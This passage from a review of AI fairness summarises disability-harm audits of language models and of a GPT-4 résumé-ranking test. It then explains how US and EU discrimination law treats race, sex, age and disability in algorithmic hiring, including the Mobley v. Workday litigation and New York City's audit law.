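*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) turns experiences like these into a test. The Microsoft team held five workshops with more than 100 disabled people and gave disabled contributors an effective veto over the categories of harm. The final 12 categories include pity, physical danger and answers that reinforce a mental health problem. The team put 175 prompts to three models and asked annotators with experience of disability to judge the 525 answers.

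After settling disagreements, the team counted 23.6% of the answers as harmful. Even harmless questions led to harmful answers 13.9% of the time. For example, an answer about frying an egg told a blind person to touch the hot pan. Someone who felt unsafe leaving the house asked what could go wrong and received a long list of dangers. That answer did what the user asked, and only a reader who knows something about agoraphobia would see why it was a bad idea.

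General-purpose filters missed nearly all the answers that the annotators considered harmful. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 1% of them and a hate speech classifier flagged 2%, all in the stereotyping category.

The annotators also disagreed with one another. Their average agreement on whether an answer was harmful was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For pity, it was only 0.09. Kim and colleagues attribute this to real differences of opinion among disabled people, which is plausible, since agreement was higher for physical danger. But the three researchers were also annotators, and a fifth rater with no experience of disability settled the disputes. Different disabled annotators might well produce a different total, though probably not one as low as the filters' 1% or 2%.

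### Audits of résumés, advice and hiring conversations

Glazko and colleagues took a real CV from a computer science student and made a second version that added a leadership award, a scholarship, a panel appearance and membership of a student association, all linked to a disability. They asked GPT-4 to rank the two versions for a research job, ten times for each disability. The second version had more achievements, so an unbiased system should have ranked it higher. The researchers repeated the test with a customised GPT-4 that they had instructed to avoid ableism and apply principles of disability justice.

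| Disability mentioned | Ranked first by GPT-4 | Ranked first by customised GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| "Disability" in general | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Blindness | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Depression | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Deafness | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Autism | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| All | 15 of 60 | 37 of 60 |

The same instructions almost eliminated the penalty for deafness but had no effect on the penalty for depression. A team that tested only the general word "disability" would have concluded that the instructions worked perfectly.

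GPT-4's explanations often described the disabled candidate's research as narrow or suggested that advocacy distracted from technical work. Some of this could be a reaction to activism rather than to disability, as in the hiring experiments that signalled sexual orientation through membership of an organisation. GPT-4 didn't penalise extra awards unrelated to disability, so it's unlikely that the additions simply cluttered the CV. The study used only one CV and one job, and GPT-4 picked a winner in three of ten comparisons between identical CVs, so small differences in the table mean little.

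*AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) tested 21 models on a much larger scale. It paired 234 ordinary questions with versions about nine types of disability. One pair is about how parents can support children's education at home, with and without a mention of vision impairments. Depending on the model, the answer to the disability version scored at least 5% worse in 23% to 57% of pairs. Averaged across models, this happened most often for speech impairments (48%).

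These percentages are hard to interpret because they leave out answers that improved. If the scores for tone varied at random, nearly half of the disability versions would score worse, and many of the reported figures for tone are between 50% and 60%. Chance would produce fewer declines in quality, since a judge that scores answers from 1 to 10 will often give both versions the same score. A direct comparison of average scores did show a significant decline for one Llama model on questions about visual impairment. The mistakes are more informative, since models recommended captions to blind people and screen readers to deaf people, and one invented a credit card programme for people with mental health conditions.

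The audits disagree about which disability fares worst. Kim and colleagues found the most harm in answers about vision (37.3%, against 17.5% for neurodiversity and learning). Of the nine types in Panda and colleagues' results, vision had the second-smallest decline in quality. The CV mentioning blindness also did relatively well with GPT-4. The tasks and questions differ, so the results may all be correct, but a developer can't use one of them to decide which disabilities need no further testing.

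In *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) had six models write 2,820 conversations between hiring managers about a candidate. They defined eight harms with the help of disabled experts, including treating a candidate as an inspiration and valuing a candidate only for diversity. At least one harm appeared in 99.7% of conversations about disabled candidates and 43.3% of those about candidates with no stated identity. Models often credited autistic candidates with extraordinary focus and portrayed blind candidates' competence as dependent on technology. Four widely used toxicity detectors flagged none of the conversations.

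The 99.7% rate partly reflects how broad the definitions of harm are. One covers offering a candidate help he hasn't asked for, such as assistive technology. A manager who asks whether the company's software works with a screen reader could be doubting the candidate or preparing to accommodate him, and the right response depends on what he has said he needs. A model trained to avoid every such remark might never mention accommodation.

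Automatic scores can also conflict with people's judgments of images. Tian and colleagues asked two image generators for "a person with a disability" and found that the results most resembled those for mobility impairment. They also compared how negatively the two generators portrayed people, focusing on mental disorders. Automatic analysis rated Stable Diffusion XL as more negative, but human evaluators rated DALL·E 3 as more negative.

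Tailored tests found harms that generic toxicity filters missed, but these filters are a weak comparison because nobody designed them to detect pity. They would probably miss condescending remarks about race too. Phutane and colleagues also tried an existing detector for covert harms that covers groups such as castes. It caught some of the harm to disabled candidates, such as doubts about their competence, but less than the tailored test did. Glazko and colleagues also successfully reused an existing procedure, adapting the correspondence study to compare CVs. Disabled people's knowledge was most useful for deciding what to count as harm.

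### Whether fairness is the wrong goal

Bennett and Keyes (2019) go further than Trewin in *What is the Point of Fairness?*, calling fairness a "highly dangerous" concept to put at the centre of work on disability and AI. They want researchers to aim instead for justice, by which they mean repairing past harm and changing who holds power, as well as treating similar people alike.

Bennett and Keyes consider software that diagnoses autism from children's faces and behaviour. Doctors diagnose white boys more readily than other children, so a fairness researcher might add more girls and children of colour to the training data. Bennett and Keyes argue that equal accuracy would still leave psychiatrists to decide who counts as autistic, and that an earlier diagnosis can expose a child to stigma and harmful therapies. They also consider software that describes the world to blind people. It would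 be fairer if it recognised household objects from poorer countries more accurately, but they argue that it would still shift judgment from the user to a commercial device and could help make surveillance technology acceptable.

These cases show that a system can treat groups equally and still be a bad idea. They don't show that measuring inequality does harm, and Bennett and Keyes accept that applying fairness is better than doing nothing. Much of their argument also applies beyond disability. Making face recognition equally accurate for every race could make it easier for police to justify using it everywhere. Bennett and Keyes also draw on general criticisms from the scholar Anna Lauren Hoffmann, including that fairness methods need well-defined traits and usually consider one identity at a time. These criticisms apply to race and gender too, so if they are right, fairness is an inadequate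 goal on every axis.

*How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* (Binns and Kirkham, 2021) also calls for a fundamentally different approach to disability, but mainly because the law treats disability differently.

In *Fairness of AI for People with Disabilities*, White makes the case for common tools. White accepts that disabled people's diversity makes fairness harder to achieve, but argues that they have much in common with others who face algorithmic bias. Too little training data can make speech recognition fail both people with speech disabilities and linguistic minorities. A hiring model that penalises long unemployment can compound earlier discrimination of any kind. White therefore wants researchers to address such problems in general terms while identifying how they affect disabled people in particular. Trewin argues that disability is different, but she also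 recommends standard toolkits such as AI Fairness 360 wherever disability data exist.

White's position fits the evidence better than a complete break with fairness methods does, but Bennett and Keyes's question of whether a system should exist still needs asking. The firm with the video interview could use common tools to find that applicants who sign never pass, if it knew which applicants sign. If it asked why software should score anyone's voice or speed, it might stop scoring them. That would also help applicants who stammer or have had a stroke, and no applicant would have to disclose a disability.

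## What the law asks for each attribute

The United States Congress has sometimes extended a discrimination rule written for one attribute to another, and sometimes passed a separate law. In 1964 it added the word "sex" to a bill against racial and religious discrimination at work, which became Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. Most of Title VII's provisions treat race and sex alike. Congress left age out and asked the Labor Department to study it first. The department's 1965 report, *The Older American Worker*, found that employers turned older people away because of assumptions about ability, some of which had a basis in fact, and rarely because of the kind of dislike that many felt toward Black people. In 1967 Congress passed the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA), which gives employers more room than Title VII does to justify their decisions. The Americans with Disabilities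 Act (ADA) of 1990 added a duty to make reasonable accommodations, which Title VII imposes only for religion.

These choices show what people concluded when they had to resolve real disputes, but they don't determine what is fair. The ADEA protects only people aged 40 and over, so a firm that rejects a 35-year-old as too old doesn't violate it, even if its reasons are baseless. Laws also reflect political bargains. Federal policy on hiring tests reversed in 2025 and 2026, but that didn't change how fair any test was to the people taking it.

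### When a government uses the attribute

The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection binds governments, so it applies to a public university or a city benefits office but not to a private employer. Courts apply strict scrutiny when a government classifies people by race, which requires the classification to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Classifications by sex receive intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial connection to an important objective. Classifications by age or disability usually need only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose.

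An attribute-aware method classifies people in this sense, because it uses a person's group to decide. A city that set a lower cut-off for Black applicants to close an equal opportunity gap would need a compelling interest as well as evidence that the method works. The Supreme Court recognised very few interests as compelling when it ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in 2023. Remedying specific discrimination that broke the law is one, but a general wish to correct for inequality in society doesn't qualify.

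Intermediate scrutiny is less demanding than strict scrutiny, but it still rules out weak statistical generalisations. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), Oklahoma defended a law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21. Police had arrested about 2% of men aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving, compared with 0.18% of women. Sex would have improved a forecast of drunk driving, but the Court found the connection too weak to justify restricting all young men. The Wisconsin Supreme Court didn't decide this question when it approved the use of gender in recidivism scores, because Loomis raised a due process claim and not an equal protection claim.

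The Court reviews age classifications far more leniently. In the same year as the Oklahoma ruling, it let Massachusetts force its state police officers to retire at 50, even though the state already gave older officers annual medical examinations that could have identified those who were unfit.

Justice John Paul Stevens pointed out in a 1995 dissent that this ranking would let a government correct discrimination against women more easily than discrimination against Black people, even though the equal protection guarantee originated in the effort to protect former slaves. Strict scrutiny makes sense as a response to the history of racial classifications, but it is a poor guide to which groups most need a correction.

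### Three statutes for employers

All three employment statutes forbid disparate treatment, which means treating people worse because of a protected trait. They also allow claims of disparate impact, where a neutral-looking rule disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. The statutes differ on what counts as adequate justification.

| | Title VII (race and sex) | ADEA (40 and over) | ADA (disability) |
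|---|---|---|---|
| Who can complain of unequal treatment | Anyone, including white people and men | People of 40 or over whose employer favours someone younger | Disabled people, including those with a past or perceived disability |
| How an employer can defend a rule with unequal effects | The rule is job-related and necessary for the business | The rule rests on a reasonable factor other than age | The rule is job-related and necessary, and no reasonable accommodation would solve the problem |
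| If a less harmful alternative exists | An employer that refuses to adopt it can lose | The employer can still win | The employer may have to provide it as an accommodation |

The Title VII test goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), which involved a real version of the diploma rule that is a problem for Eidelson's theory. The company required a high school diploma for its better jobs. This excluded Black workers at a higher rate, and the company couldn't show that workers needed a diploma to do those jobs.

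The Supreme Court allowed impact claims about age in 2005 but made them harder to win. Jackson, Mississippi, had given its junior police officers proportionally larger raises than its senior ones, who were older. The city wanted to match what nearby forces paid. The Court accepted this goal as reasonable without asking whether the city could have kept its recruits in a way that disadvantaged older officers less.

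An accurate generalisation about men and women does not justify disparate treatment by sex. The Los Angeles water department made women contribute almost 15% more than men to their pensions because women live longer on average. In 1978 the Supreme Court accepted that women live longer on average but ruled against the department, because Title VII protects individuals and many women die younger than many men. The same reasoning would exclude a sex term like the one in the kidney equation from most employment decisions, however well it fitted the data.

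In 1991 Congress banned employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This affects Hardt and colleagues' method, which sets a cut-off for each group. The ban doesn't list age or disability. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that the ADEA lets employers favour older workers over younger ones, and the ADA doesn't allow complaints that an employer favoured someone for being disabled. A correction that uses the protected attribute can therefore be illegal for race but probably legal under federal law for age.

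The law is less clear about mitigations that act earlier. New Haven discarded the results of a fire department promotion exam because almost no Black candidates had scored high enough. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that this was racial discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. But the Court accepted that an employer may try to make a test fair to every race before anyone takes it. Reweighing training data is like designing a test in that it happens before anyone applies, but like discarding the results in that it uses individuals' race to change who gets selected.

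### One hiring tool and four attributes

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies issued in 1978. If a racial, ethnic or sex group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference can count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on very few people.

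The guidelines do not cover age or disability. Some auditors judge age gaps by the 0.8 threshold, which comes from rules about other attributes. This may be sensible for screening, but it has no official standing.

In a hypothetical example, an employer uses a timed memory game to screen 10,000 applicants for a customer service job, and 38% pass.

| Attribute | Lower pass rate | Higher pass rate | Ratio | Does the four-fifths rule apply? |
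|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 30% of 2,000 Black applicants | 40% of 8,000 white applicants | 0.75 | Yes |
| Sex | 36% of 5,000 women | 40% of 5,000 men | 0.90 | Yes |
| Age | 30% of 2,000 aged 40 and over | 40% of 8,000 under 40 | 0.75 | No |
| Disability | 38% of 500 disabled applicants | 38% of 9,500 others | 1.00 | No |

On race, the employer fails the four-fifths rule and would have to show that the job requires what the game measures. Even if it did, a Black applicant could win by showing that the employer refused to use another test, such as a practice phone call, that predicts performance equally well with a smaller racial gap.

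The employer passes the four-fifths rule on sex. But a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 25,000 times, so a woman could still bring a claim under the same Title VII test.

The age figures are identical to the race figures, but the employer only has to show that testing memory and speed was reasonable. The practice phone call wouldn't defeat that defence. The gap may also be concentrated among applicants over 60, as in the earlier example of different age cut-offs. Appeals courts disagree about whether people over 50 or 60 can bring an impact claim when a rule doesn't disadvantage people over 40 as a group.

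The employer may have broken the law on disability even though the statistical parity difference for disability is zero. A blind applicant may have an excellent memory but fail the game because she can't see it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) uses almost the same example in its guidance, *The ADA and AI* (2022). Rejecting her is unlawful if she could do the essential parts of the job, with an accommodation where the law requires one. Evidence that the game is valid for most people doesn't change this.

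### What the 2022 guidance said about disability

The EEOC, which enforces the federal employment statutes, warned employers in its guidance about vendors who call their tools "bias-free". These vendors have typically compared average results by race or sex and changed the tool to shrink the gaps. The EEOC explained that doing the same for disability wouldn't guarantee that the tool never screens out a disabled person, because "each disability is unique". One person can fail because of a disability even if other disabled people do well.

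The guidance also noted that a vendor testing a tool on current employees generally can't know who is disabled. Employers can't easily collect this information either, because the ADA restricts questions about disability before a job offer.

Another of its examples concerns the outcome a model learns to predict. Someone with post-traumatic stress disorder might score badly on a test of ignoring distractions, and the test might correctly predict that she would struggle in a typical office. But she would be entitled to a quiet workstation or noise-cancelling headphones, and might do well with them. A model trained on employees in typical conditions would label her unqualified, and equal opportunity difference would then leave her out.

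Group comparisons can still be useful for disability. The EEOC suggested that employers ask vendors if they had checked whether their tool disadvantages disabled people and whether the traits it measures correlate with particular disabilities. It treated these checks as an addition to accommodation and accessible design.

The EEOC has since taken down its guidance on hiring algorithms under both Title VII and the ADA, which Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (May 2025) describes as "later deleted". The guidance stated that it had no legal force and only explained existing requirements, so removing it left the ADA's provisions on screening out and accommodation in place.

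### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The larger change is in enforcement. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which declared a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation*, 2026). Under a September 2025 memorandum, the EEOC closed its investigations of charges based only on disparate impact and told the people who had filed the charges that they could sue on their own.

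In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are unconstitutional as the EEOC had interpreted them, including in the Uniform Guidelines. The office reasoned that employers may take race into account to avoid an impact claim, which raises constitutional concerns, so unequal effects should serve only as evidence of intentional discrimination (HR Law Watch, *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny*, 2026). Officials said that employers need only show that a practice is reasonable and serves a valid purpose (The Washington Times, 2026). That would bring the test for race and sex much closer to the weaker one for age.

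The constitutional argument rests largely on the claim that pressure to consider race is suspect, because courts apply strict scrutiny to racial classifications. Pressure to consider age or disability raises no comparable problem, since governments may classify people by either for any rational purpose. The government has still extended its enforcement policy to age, although its main legal argument doesn't support the extension. Seyfarth describes a former Amazon driver who complained under both Title VII and the ADEA that delivery quotas left no time for bathroom breaks. The EEOC closed the charge, and the driver sued the agency.

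The EEOC also plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, which include the four-fifths rule. The law firm Ogletree reported that the government, in its regulatory agenda, projected final action on the interpretive parts in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Seyfarth notes that the record-keeping requirements are being handled separately, on a slower schedule. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the EEO-1 to EEO-6 reports, in which employers count their workers by race and sex.

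None of these steps repeals the statutes. A Justice Department opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind judges, and applicants can still bring impact claims themselves. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40 Year Old Guidance* reports that former agency leaders called the opinion a risk to employers. An employer that stopped testing its tools because of it could still lose a private lawsuit. Comparing selection rates remains useful under the new policy because, as Ogletree points out, data can help prove disparate treatment too.

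### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known private lawsuit about a hiring algorithm covers all four attributes. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He sued Workday in 2023, and other applicants later joined him. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

| Claim | What Judge Rita Lin has decided |
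|---|---|
| Race | Mobley's impact claim could proceed (July 2024). Another plaintiff's claim as an Asian American could not (June 2026). |
| Sex | The plaintiffs could add claims about sex to the lawsuit. |
| Age | Mobley's impact claim could proceed (July 2024), other applicants could join it (May 2025), and the ADEA covers job applicants' impact claims (March 2026). |
| Disability | Mobley's impact claim could proceed (July 2024). The claim of a cancer survivor with asthma failed in March 2026 and returned with new facts in June. |

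In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin (2024) dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims on race, age and disability proceed. She also held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers. Clearinghouse's case summary, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, quotes her reasoning that the number and speed of the rejections suggested that the software was relying on something other than qualifications, "such as a protected trait". At this early stage, the same rejections supported claims on all three axes, though they couldn't show which trait, if any, was responsible.

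For each attribute, the plaintiffs needed a different explanation of how the software could detect it. Mobley's résumé listed his degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college for men, and his graduation year, 1995. For disability, he pointed to personality tests that might reveal depression. Lin dismissed the cancer survivor's original claim because it contained no facts about how the tools discriminated by physical disability (HR Dive, 2026). In her amended complaint, the survivor argued that software can pick up medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery. According to HRExaminer's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, screening tools are unlikely to reveal cancer or asthma, though applications give away a good deal about race, age and gender. That is reasonable for asthma, but software could penalise a cancer survivor for a long gap in employment without ever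 identifying the reason.

On age, Workday argued that the ADEA's impact provision protects employees but not applicants, as two federal appeals courts outside California have held. Judge Lin disagreed in March 2026. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately. The same dispute could not arise over race, because Title VII's impact provision explicitly mentions applicants.

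The June 2026 ruling on California law may be especially important as federal enforcement recedes. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Lin allowed claims under the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act because the plaintiffs say Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Applicants who live elsewhere can therefore use California law too. Lin dismissed the Asian American plaintiff's federal race claim on procedural grounds, because the earlier complaint had alleged racial discrimination only against Black applicants and the plaintiffs hadn't asked to add another group.

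The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to represent classes of applicants on all four attributes. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes Workday's argument that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data Workday had to hand over doesn't include it. Age is usually the easiest of these attributes to record, but even a simple measure can fail if the data leaves it out.

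Workday also argues that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weak evidence either way, because most applications fail at any employer. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) gives the plaintiffs' figures for 2024, when employers using Workday received more than 356 million applications and made more than 27 million offers, about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance independently, about one person in 2,700 would get 100 rejections in a row, which would still be many people among millions of applicants. The plaintiffs need selection rates by group, which individual histories can't provide.

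### New York City's audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, requires a yearly independent audit of automated hiring tools. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most successful group, as in the four-fifths rule, but the law sets no minimum ratio. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations such as Hispanic women, which makes it better than most fairness research at finding gaps between combined groups. It leaves out age and disability, so an audit of the memory game would include the ratio of 0.75 for race but not the same ratio for age, and nothing about the blind applicant.

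Categories with less than 2% of the data can be excluded from the ratio, but the published summary must still give their size and selection rate. A percentage cutoff is a poor test of reliability. Among the 10,000 applicants for the customer service job, the rule would exempt a group of 199, whose selection rate has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points. But in an audit of 500 people, it would require a ratio for a group of 10, whose selection rate has a standard error of about 15 points.

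The city takes its racial and ethnic categories from the federal EEO-1 form, which the EEOC proposes to stop collecting. Jordan Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that a state audit in December 2025 called enforcement "ineffective", citing misrouted complaints and superficial reviews. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

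### Different boundaries in the European Union

The European Union's equality directives also treat attributes differently, but they divide them in another way.

| Attribute | Where the directives apply | When an employer may treat groups differently |
|---|---|---|
| Race and ethnic origin | Work, education, social protection, goods and services | Mainly when a job truly requires it |
| Sex | Work, social security, goods and services | Mainly when a job truly requires it |
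| Age | Work | Also for a legitimate aim, such as employment policy, if the means are appropriate and necessary |
| Disability | Work | Mainly when a job truly requires it, with a duty to accommodate |

These directives therefore cover a lender that scores customers by race or sex but not one that scores them by age or disability, although many countries' own laws go further. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exception that let insurers charge men and women different prices, and since December 2012 insurers have had to ignore sex when pricing new contracts. They can still price by age, using much the same statistical reasoning.

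The employment directive is unusually permissive about age. In 2007 the Court accepted compulsory retirement in Spain, partly because it could open up jobs for others. This reasoning resembles the argument about sharing opportunities over complete lives. The United States had abolished most mandatory retirement in 1986. Lawmakers and judges in both systems considered age carefully and reached opposite conclusions, so neither conclusion can simply follow from what age is.

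The Court does set limits, and in 2005 it rejected a German rule that let employers hire anyone over 52 on temporary contracts without giving a reason. The Court approved of the rule's aim, which was to help older unemployed people, but objected that it depended on age alone and ignored whether a worker had been unemployed. A designer who uses age as a stand-in for some other disadvantage could face the same objection.

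The EU directive requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for disabled people unless the burden would be disproportionate, so a disabled employee can ask for different hours without showing that the current ones disadvantage disabled people as a group. The directive has no equivalent duty for religion. A Muslim employee who needs time to pray would usually have to argue that the working hours put people of her religion at a particular disadvantage.

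EU law also affects which gaps anyone can measure. Data protection rules give special protection to information about racial or ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation, but not to age or sex, so a developer needs a legal exception to test a tool for racial or disability bias but not for age or sex bias. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, created such an exception for developers of high-risk systems, which include most hiring tools. It allowed them to process specially protected data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided that other data, such as synthetic records, wouldn't work and that they deleted the protected data afterwards. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to organisations that use AI without developing it.
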